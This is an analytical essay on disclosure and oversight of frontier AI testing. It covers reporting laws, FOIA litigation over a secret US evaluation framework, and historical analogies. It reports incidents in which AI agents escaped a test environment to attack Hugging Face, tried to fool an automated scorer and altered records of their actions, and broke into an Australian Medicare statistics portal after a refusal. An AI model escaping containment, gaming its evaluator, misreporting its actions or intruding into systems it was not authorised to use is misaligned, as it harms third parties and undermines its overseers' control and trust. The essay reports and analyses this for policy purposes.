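In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when some of them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Willison (2026), a programmer who watched OpenAI's later conference talk about the attack, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been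 revoked.

Hugging Face published a technical account that included lines of code on 29 July. On 26 August, 41 days after the first disclosure, OpenAI published a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risk, published 91 pages the same day.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Outside analysts at METR and Redwood corrected this account after studying about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer who had read only the July account might have hidden the answers more carefully, which would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

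But OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the trouble had begun in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

In its complaint of 1 September, Protect Democracy contrasts the "speed and transparency" of this response with the government's secrecy about its own tests. By then OpenAI had known for nearly three weeks about another break-in, at an Australian government website, and had not told the Australian government. Hugging Face had already told the public that someone had attacked it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept that attack quiet for long, but nobody in Australia had noticed the break-in there.

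### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal holds totals rather than patients' records, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

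The dates below are Australian. Most come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Period | Days | Who knew | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody | Both OpenAI and Services Australia had failed to notice |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI | OpenAI's |
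| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Also Services Australia, once it opened the email | Mostly the government's |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | Also the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber officials | The government's, though OpenAI could have spoken too |

Someone knew about the break-in for 43 days before the public did. OpenAI accounts for 29 of those days and the government for 14.

OpenAI's part in the delay is hard to defend. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the break-in, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). Nine days later, at 2.42 am, the company emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. In October The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quoted Jason Kwon, OpenAI's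 chief strategy officer, telling a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

The government's handling was more mixed. Staff opened the email after about 36 hours and then had to check that the flaw was real, as they would with any tip from a public inbox. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that they confirmed it on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear for about four more days, which looks like a plain failure to pass on the news.

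Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the break-in on 24 September. Officials may have needed the last five days before that to investigate three other government systems that the agent might have reached. But the released messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready, so the government may have waited partly to manage the news.

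### Would the reporting laws have helped?

Probably not much in the Australian case. New York's statute lists four kinds of reportable incident, and California's list is the same. Three of them require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophe, which the statute defines as more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

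In the remaining kind of incident, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The Hugging Face attack arguably meets this last description, because the agents altered records of what they had done. OpenAI could reply that they were trying to fool a scorer rather than the company. No public information shows whether OpenAI filed a report in California, and the records exemption prevents anyone from finding out through a records request. The Medicare agent bypassed a website's defences, but there is no public sign that it deceived OpenAI, so that break-in probably wasn't reportable.

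Even if it had been, OpenAI's report would have gone to an office in California, not to Services Australia. It would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the agency got its email. The California officials may forward reports to several American recipients, but the statute doesn't mention foreign governments or victims. New York's and the EU's reporting rules don't require developers to tell victims either. A prompt private warning would have been more useful to the Australian agency than any of these reports.

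Australia had left notification to the companies' discretion, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to its parliament. In November Albanese promised to make reporting compulsory, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that report in time will probably get some protection from penalties. This would encourage reporting without keeping the lessons from incidents secret.

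### Near misses in the air

Since the 1970s, aviation has offered leniency to people who report incidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

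The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a system for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. It removes names and other identifying details, publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database, and issues newsletters and alerts. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and meets some other conditions. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

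NASA's system removes names from pilots' reports and publishes the accounts, so other pilots can read in detail how a colleague misheard an instruction. The American AI laws keep both the identities and the accounts confidential. Lawmakers could answer that removing names works much better for the hundreds of thousands of pilots in the United States than for a handful of frontier developers. A reader who learned that "a developer's agents attacked a model-hosting site in July" would immediately know which company it was. But aviation doesn't rely on anonymity when the harm is serious. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes separately and publishes reports that name the airline.

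### Protected information and a public review board

In 2002 Congress created a program that more closely resembles the AI laws. Companies that run power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure can voluntarily send the Department of Homeland Security information about their weaknesses. If the department accepts it as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, it becomes exempt from FOIA and state disclosure laws, and regulators may not use it against the company. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority risks up to a year in prison. The department may still use it to issue public warnings that do not reveal the source.

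The legal protection did not lead to many submissions. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that companies were still unsure who would see their information and how officials would use it, and it urged the department to encourage wider use of the program. This is some evidence that promising secrecy is not enough to make companies report. AI companies may behave differently, particularly where the law compels them to report.

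The Cyber Safety Review Board, by contrast, published its findings. Created on President Biden's orders in 2021, it brought together government officials and private security experts to investigate major cyber incidents. The last of its three reports, in April 2024, covered Chinese hackers' use of a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called the company's security culture inadequate.

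It also got Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 the company published a post giving what it considered the most likely explanation of how the hackers obtained the key. It later told the Board that it had no evidence for this explanation, but it didn't update the post until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. If the report had been confidential, the Board could have learned the same thing while Microsoft's customers went on believing the old explanation.

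The Board could not compel testimony, and some of its members worked for companies with a commercial interest in its findings. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies, and they never published that investigation. The Board therefore did not exist when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the outsiders who investigated the attack did so at OpenAI's invitation.

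### Which details prevent a repeat

After the Medicare break-in, Services Australia needed the exact requests that had made its server run the agent's commands. OpenAI's email described the flaw in general terms and offered supporting evidence, which was sensible because the requests amounted to a working attack. Other agencies with similar portals needed to know which software was affected and what traces to look for in their logs. Publishing the software's name before a fix would have helped attackers, so officials should have warned those agencies privately first.

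Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, even a short gap between publishing a flaw and fixing it is dangerous. VulnCheck's median of 80 days is much longer, but it measures the time until a flaw is listed as exploited, so the two figures do not directly conflict.

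Other AI developers needed to know only that a model running without its usual safeguards had live internet access, met a refusal and looked for a way around it, and that OpenAI did not find out until it searched old records. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from these facts.

The Hugging Face reports contain similar lessons. The agents misbehaved most when they had a very large budget and a task that might be impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on their improvised message board, 93% came from the hardest 22%, so a hard task was about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one. Developers can use this finding to remove impossible tasks or watch them more closely, and it doesn't help anyone trying to break into a company.

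The published detail that an agent made Hugging Face's server return unrelated files, using a malicious dataset it had designed, could help an attacker more. Hugging Face could fix its own server before publishing the technical account, but other sites that process uploaded datasets in the same way might have the same flaw, and their operators should be told about it before the public is.

OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents, and Forlini could not find out why. Other developers could use the prompt to check whether their own instructions might encourage the same behaviour. Attackers would probably learn little from it, because ExploitGym supplies standard prompt templates that companies can use as they are or adapt.

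New York's office could publish lessons like these, because the RAISE Act lets its yearly report include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. California's statute requires only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

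## Oversight by courts, legislatures and the press

Outsiders who want a withheld document can sue for it, ask a legislator to read it in private, or find a reporter whose sources have seen it. People have tried all three to find out about the American review of frontier models. The lawsuit has got furthest, although so far it has produced only a list of documents and blacked-out pages.

### From the request to the refusal

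On 7 August 2026, three days after officials went over the framework with AI companies, Protect Democracy sent almost identical FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework, the terms of the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, the names of the companies in each, and the legal authority for both. It also asked the agencies to release anything they could separate from exempt material, and to justify each refusal in an index.

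An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request. A requester whose main work is informing the public can ask for faster treatment of an urgent matter, and the agency then has ten days to decide. According to Protect Democracy, ONCD wrote on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office wanted the request delivered another way, and the other two agencies did not reply in time.

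Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its lawyers asked the judge to order the agencies to produce the records or justify withholding them by 30 September (Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues, 2026, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*). They admitted that judges seldom grant such orders in FOIA cases, but cited cases where judges had done so because the records would have lost their value if delayed. In 2006, for example, a judge sped up a request for records about warrantless wiretapping while Congress was debating it.

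By mid-September the science office had released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. They showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel told Marcus that she expected to agree on a schedule for further records "very soon", so the release came before the two sides' September agreement. On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record.

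ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October, 84 days after the request. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the agreement, but such agreements usually set a timetable for searching and answering and do not promise that records will be released. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

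### The four exemptions

The index describes three groups of records.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies who the trusted partners were, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government can withhold a page if even one exemption is valid. To obtain any part of the framework, Protect Democracy must therefore defeat all three exemption claims for that part.

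Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects "cyber threat indicators" (such as the address of a server hackers are using) and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. It is a weak basis for withholding the framework, because officials wrote the framework themselves and it reportedly describes a procedure. It is only a slightly stronger basis for withholding a list of customers.

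Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government has obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. ONCD says it is withholding the trusted partners' names because they derive from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. This is probably the government's strongest claim, since few companies publish their customer lists. That claim would not cover any written criteria officials used to choose among the customers.

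The index also confirms part of what Protect Democracy had alleged. By 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were telling AI companies which partners could have a model early. The index also suggests how those partners were chosen, possibly from the companies' customer lists. If so, a start-up that wants early access may do better to ask OpenAI or Anthropic than the White House.

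Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government invokes three privileges, which cover advice given before a decision, communications with the President and his close advisers, and communications between lawyers and clients.

The draft order is the kind of record Exemption 5 is meant to protect, because it predates the signed order and differs from it. But it is also the only record the government cites on the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law here. FOIA might not require the government to disclose that interpretation. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington let the FBI withhold an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal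 Counsel because the FBI had not adopted the opinion's reasoning.

The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. By then Protect Democracy was asking only for terms that agencies had given to AI companies, so perhaps no such document exists. Alternatively, the terms may be with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Protect Democracy did not sue.

### Unclassified in August, classified in October

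Protect Democracy's lawyers argue that the framework appears to be unclassified. They cite an unnamed official who said so in August, and Executive Order 14409, which uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking.

The government's simplest answer is that the official was wrong. Under *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), courts hold the government to an earlier disclosure only if it was official, was documented and matches the information requested. An anonymous remark to a reporter does not meet that test. Showing the text to selected companies doesn't make it public either, particularly if their staff promised confidentiality.

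Officials may also have classified the framework after the request arrived, which the rules allow if nobody with proper authority has already made it public. But it would be hard to explain what had changed. If disclosure could do grave damage in October, officials took a large risk in August when they went over the text with a roomful of company employees. Bot Mutiny's account of the index gives no date for the classification, and a judge could ask for one.

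Perhaps only some sentences are classified and the official was speaking of the rest. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* gives this some support, reporting the White House's position that aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret. If so, ONCD should be able to release the other sentences, but it claims that it cannot reasonably separate any. That is hard to believe of the whole document, because the government has already published the 30-day limit and the existence of trusted partners in the order itself, and repeating them could hardly do any damage.

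In the letter, ONCD also writes that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that matches none of the three levels of classification. This may be a slip, but the government will have to correct it in a sworn statement if the case continues.

The government has a better security argument for withholding the emails than for withholding the framework. A foreign intelligence service could use a complete list of organisations holding an unreleased model to decide where to try to steal it. But classified messages may normally go only to people with clearances, over approved systems. Either the AI companies had such people and systems, or someone classified the emails after they were sent.

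American judges give substantial weight to an agency's sworn explanation of why information is classified, and they very rarely overrule it. The August remark will probably matter most by giving the judge a reason to read the seven pages in private, which FOIA allows.

### How often officials classify too much

Whether judges should defer so readily depends partly on how often officials get classification wrong. In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government classified far too much, and that secrecy had become a form of regulation hidden from the public. It noted about 400,000 Top Secret designations in 1995, and Moynihan doubted that so many disclosures could each do exceptionally grave damage. The figure exaggerates the problem, because most of those designations carried over an earlier decision into a new document.

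A 2006 audit by the Information Security Oversight Office is closer to the present case because it examined records that outsiders had already been able to read. Agencies had taken more than 25,000 records off the open shelves of the National Archives. The auditors sampled 1,353 and judged that 24% clearly did not qualify for classification and another 12% were doubtful. The panel that hears appeals against classification has released all or part of roughly seven in ten documents it has ruled on. People mostly appeal when they already suspect a mistake, so the rate for all classified documents must be lower, perhaps much lower.

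The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that auditors had found classification errors in the department but no sign of widespread misclassification. But in January 2022 Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, told two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security, partly by making it harder to share information with allies and the public.

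Classification mistakes are common enough to justify having a judge check the seven-page AI framework before accepting its classification, although this evidence does not show that officials were wrong to classify it.

### A draft, or the rule in use?

The government's claim under Exemption 5 looks weaker. The privilege for advice covers documents that officials write before a decision as part of making it, but not an agency's "working law", the rules and policies it applies. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court reasoned that the public has little interest in reasons an agency considered and rejected, but a strong interest in the reasons behind the policy it adopted.

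The government can argue that the framework is still changing, as Forlini's phrase "current draft" suggests. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), published on 5 August by The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, mentions "the evolving nature of the document" as one defence of the secrecy. In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court let agencies withhold draft opinions that turned out to be their last on a proposed rule, because the agencies had never treated them as final.

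That case doesn't help because officials were still using the framework. They announced that it was complete, and OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review about a month later. Agencies often amend their rules, but the current version applies until they do.

Officials need some rule for handling a model that a company submits under a voluntary framework, and that rule guides the agencies even if it doesn't bind the company. This weakens the objection that such a framework is not law of any kind, but the objection is still serious because the doctrine developed around documents that decide people's cases.

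The closest precedent is *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), about President Obama's 2010 directive on foreign aid. The White House had published a summary but withheld the text as a presidential communication. It did not claim the text was classified. Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle read the directive and ordered its release. It was a final order that had circulated well beyond the President's close advisers, and she objected to governance by "secret law". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed his own request for the AI framework and makes a similar argument about final decisions. He told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege". This is slightly overstated, because the privilege can sometimes cover a document in an agency's files.

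The presence of companies at the meeting makes it harder for the government to withhold records under Exemption 5 than under Exemption 1. Exemption 5 applies only to documents that stay within or between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to documents exchanged between Native American tribes and the government, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. OpenAI and Google have at least as much at stake in how the government reviews their products as the tribes did in that case.

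Since 2016, an agency withholding a document under Exemption 5 has also had to foresee harm from its release. According to ONCD's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026), the office's response letters confirm that it has considered this standard, but a judge would want the office to identify the harm.

Protect Democracy could win all of these arguments and still not get the framework, because the outcome probably depends on Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. The working-law doctrine limits Exemption 5, not Exemption 1. Huvelle's decision does not bind other judges, and it concerned an unclassified document.

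### What Congress can see

FOIA, by its own terms, gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, but the Justice Department reads this as covering each chamber and its committees rather than individual members. Republicans chaired the committees in 2026, so a Democrat who wanted the framework could usually only ask for it.

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, and the law requires intelligence agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. That duty may not cover the whole review, because testing a commercial product is not obviously an intelligence activity, and ONCD, the Treasury and the Commerce Department mostly answer to other committees.

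Senator Warner's experience suggests that access to secrets can be patchy. He is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and heard about the Mythos tests from the head of the NSA. Yet on 4 August he and four other Democratic senators were still writing to ask the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by his office. In what appears to be the same letter, posted by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No answer seems to be public.

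Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, called it "disappointing" that the White House had blocked the framework's release. She did not say whether she had read it, and as far as press coverage shows, no member of Congress has claimed to have done so. Trahan has a particular reason to want the framework because she and the Republican Jay Obernolte wrote a draft federal AI law, the Great American AI Act, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as bipartisan.

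Hickok points out that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Even without a role in the order, the office can investigate federal programs at Congress's request and has a legal right to agencies' records. However, it cannot sue for records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence.

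Congress has more power when the administration needs something from it. In late summer the administration needed money for the new fiscal year and an extension of the 2015 information-sharing Act, both by 30 September. The Senate passed a stopgap bill on 8 August that would fund the government and extend the Act until 11 December. The House's first version left out the Act. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, said he would block a longer extension unless he got policy changes that, according to Florence and colleagues, were unrelated. Paul was the lawmaker best placed to demand the GOLD EAGLE terms, but he was bargaining for these other changes.

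Groups across the political spectrum have told Congress that it needs the framework's text. The Center for Democracy and Technology's letter of 9 September had 28 signatories, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, but wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that lawmakers writing rules for frontier AI should have full access to the framework.

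Several lawmakers want to make testing compulsory or put it into law. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary review with a mandatory one by the NSA, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Congress could pass such a bill, and even write a public threshold into it, without seeing the framework, but it would have to guess whether the current review works and what companies have already agreed to.

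### A state legislature without the federal text

State legislators have a weaker claim to federal documents than Congress does, because no law entitles them to see any. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, described the effect of this in a sworn statement for Protect Democracy. California was considering SB 813, a bill by his colleague Jerry McNerney, and Becker had voted for it. The bill would create a state commission and a process for designating independent organisations to check AI systems. Developers could choose whether to seek certification.

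In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, Becker (2026) writes that the California legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". The state-approved checkers might set standards for cybersecurity, model autonomy and preventing model theft, but legislators could not tell whether these would repeat, add to or contradict the federal framework. He also worries that federal officials will claim their policy overrides the state's.

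A contradiction between the federal framework and SB 813 would do limited harm, since both are voluntary and California can amend its own scheme. The federal benchmark covers only cyber capability, so much of SB 813 would not overlap with it. A voluntary framework is also weak grounds for overriding state law, which normally takes a federal statute or a binding regulation. To judge that risk properly, California's lawyers would still want to see the framework's legal basis, but the government has withheld the only record it cites.

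Becker's argument about timing is weaker. He signed the statement on 30 August and urged disclosure before the session's final votes. California's constitution stops the legislature from passing most bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year, and Protect Democracy filed its suit on 1 September, so no court order could have informed those votes. Becker's other argument is stronger. He says legislators would also need the text later, to put a new law into effect and correct it.

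His best evidence is how California handled SB 813. An early version of the bill linked certification to legal liability, and consumer advocates opposed it. Legislators removed the provision in public, and the advocates dropped their opposition. Nobody outside the invited companies had a similar chance to object to the federal framework.

### Britain's committee for secret work

Britain gives the Intelligence and Security Committee, nine members from both Houses of Parliament, access to secret work and expects them to publish what they can. The committee oversees MI5, MI6, the signals agency GCHQ and some intelligence work elsewhere in government. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the Prime Minister nominates the members and Parliament appoints them. They report to Parliament, but the Prime Minister can require them to remove sensitive passages. Asterisks in the published text mark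 the removed passages.

That is more than the public has received from Congress about the AI review, but the British committee depends heavily on the government's cooperation. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question the officials it needed. In 2019 the Prime Minister's office delayed the committee's report on Russia until after a general election. Unlike American committees, the British committee cannot issue subpoenas or cut budgets.

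The Intelligence and Security Committee's remit may not cover AI testing. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the science department, which is not on the published list of bodies the committee oversees. The committee has complained for years that ministers keep moving security work into departments that it does not oversee. A House of Commons committee examines the science department, but its members do not routinely see secret material. Parliament could therefore question GCHQ in private about its part in testing a model and question the institute in public, and no single committee would hear both answers.

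### Secret uses of systems that nobody can explain

Overseers who have access to secret AI programs may still not understand them. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, argues that AI makes secret government work harder to control. The two black boxes are national security secrecy, which prevents outsiders from seeing what agencies do, and modern AI systems, which often give answers that even their operators cannot explain.

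If an intelligence agency uses a model to choose whose messages to read, a judge or senator with full access to the file may find only a name and a score. If an analyst had made the choice, they could ask for the reasons and test them. Deeks fears that legislators, judges and even the agency's own lawyers will struggle to tell whether a decision based on a model was lawful or competent. She has suggested that Congress treat the riskiest uses somewhat like covert action, which requires the President's approval and notice to the intelligence committees.

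Her argument is about governments that use AI, so it applies only partly to governments that test it. Any legislator could follow the framework, which is seven pages of ordinary prose. Her argument better fits the reported tests of Mythos on classified networks. Warner had access and repeated a dramatic conclusion, which an unnamed official then described much more narrowly. Warner needed someone with him who could ask how the test worked.

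An objection to Deeks is that overseers can often judge a system without being able to explain how it works. They can check how many of the people it picked turned out to be innocent, much as a regulator can approve a drug whose mechanism is unclear. This works only if the agency keeps those records and lets outsiders see them, so secrecy is probably a more serious obstacle than the difficulty of explaining the system.

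### Reporting on a document nobody will show

Justin Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet that had published at least five articles on the order and its effects by the end of August. Hendrix (2026) swears in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* that its coverage has to rely on officials' descriptions, anonymous sources and inference. The outlet had covered classified programs before, but never rules that were reportedly unclassified and that a handful of private companies could read but the press could not.

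He lists stories he cannot finish. Reporters can't check officials' statements against the text or tell readers which companies take part. He would also like to know whether access has favoured government insiders or donors. He does not allege that it has, but he says nobody outside can rule it out.

The press has done better than his statement might suggest. Axios published a fairly detailed account of the framework within days, and most of what the public knows about the text comes from such leaks. But sources who have promised confidentiality take a risk by talking, and they choose what to leave out.

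Hendrix argues that records released late are worth little because they have lost their news value. Protect Democracy's wait of 84 days was short by FOIA standards. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked the FBI in February for records about its election work and waited 228 days. According to the Cato Institute's *The FBI Built Secret AI "Election" Investigation Rules* (2026), the bureau released 34 of 41 pages, none of which answered his questions. The pages included a paper on when agents may investigate AI-generated political content. The FBI blacked out the sentence listing what triggers an investigation, using an exemption for law-enforcement techniques, but left in the surrounding text on free speech. The writer could still report, three weeks before the midterm elections, which rule the FBI had withheld.

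## Releasing part of the information

Officials can release part of a document and withhold the rest. The FBI blacked out one sentence of its election paper and released the text around it. Suppose an agency holds a 30-page report on an AI model's hacking ability, and two of the pages contain working exploits. The agency has at least five ways to release some of what it knows.

| Form | What the agency does | What outsiders still lack |
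|---|---|---|
| Redaction with stated reasons | Publishes the report with the exploits blacked out and a note saying why | The exploits, and proof that the note is accurate |
| Public summary | Writes two new pages giving the main findings | The evidence, and any sign of what the summary omits |
| Vetted access | Lets approved researchers read all 30 pages in confidence | Everything the researchers may not repeat |
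| Delayed release | Publishes the whole report on a set date or after a set event, such as a patch | The findings while they are newest |
| Attestation | Has an independent auditor read the report and state publicly whether the tests were sound | The findings themselves |

Readers depend more on the writer's honesty with a summary than with a redacted document, because they can't see what a summary leaves out. In a redacted document, black bars show that something is missing and roughly how much.

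### The bird flu papers

In 2011 American officials tried to combine redaction with vetted access. H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two research teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its to *Nature*.

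The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) describes how the two viruses differed. Kawaoka's team put a modified piece of H5N1 into the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic, and the hybrid killed no ferrets. Fouchier's team started with H5N1 itself and found that five genetic changes were enough to make it spread.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, what the journals should print. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over either journal. The board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH announced this in a December 2011 statement, reprinted in the National Academies'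 *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). NIH added that the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

Under this plan the public would have learned the most important fact, that H5N1 could spread between mammals through the air, which nobody had known until then. But laboratories that monitor flu in birds also wanted the list of mutations, so that they could recognise a dangerous strain early. The plan therefore relied, like the general argument for secrecy, on officials being able to tell the right people in private.

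In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of the two papers. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers, given how urgently health officials needed the results. Nobody had a practical way to give the details to laboratories worldwide and still keep them confidential. Some participants said that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the teams had used well-known methods.

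The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought Fouchier's revised paper would not help anyone do harm soon, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the data to help with monitoring, and feared other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to withhold health information. The six dissenters called the paper's data "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that the benefits would come soon, since existing monitoring was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread.

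### Why nobody built the private channel

The reversal is only partial evidence against redaction, because after the first vote the authors clarified their results, and the board saw new unpublished data and heard a classified briefing. The board never said how much each of these influenced its decision.

Board members said it mattered that there was no way to share the details selectively. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, recalled officials telling them that legal and security obstacles had made this impossible, according to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012). Another member, Ken Berns, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to distribute the details.

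When the two teams agreed to share their results with only a few people, export law made it harder to share them with anyone abroad. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but only if researchers share the results freely. The agreement to limit distribution ended that exemption, and American and Dutch controls began to apply. The government needed licences from both countries before the board's international experts could read the revised papers, on paper copies that they had to give back.

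The controls lasted longer in the Netherlands. GBH reports that Fouchier could not submit his revised paper to *Science* because the Dutch government had not lifted them. The government granted a licence in late April, and *Science* published the paper in June, six months after the board's first advice became public. *Nature* had published Kawaoka's paper, which was also delayed, in May.

A working channel would have needed criteria for what information to restrict, someone to store that information, a way to judge applicants, penalties for passing it on, and arrangements for sharing it across borders. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might solve these problems, since the government already vetted scientists who wanted to handle certain pathogens. The board urged the government to build a channel quickly for future cases.

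The government concentrated on reviewing risky projects before funding them. Epstein writes that under a 2013 policy, the health department would fund certain H5N1 experiments only if it expected researchers to share the results broadly. The policy avoided the need for a private channel by turning down work whose results would have to stay private. Officials who test AI models can't turn down an awkward result in advance, but they could decide before each test, when nobody knows whether the result will embarrass anyone, which parts of it they will publish.

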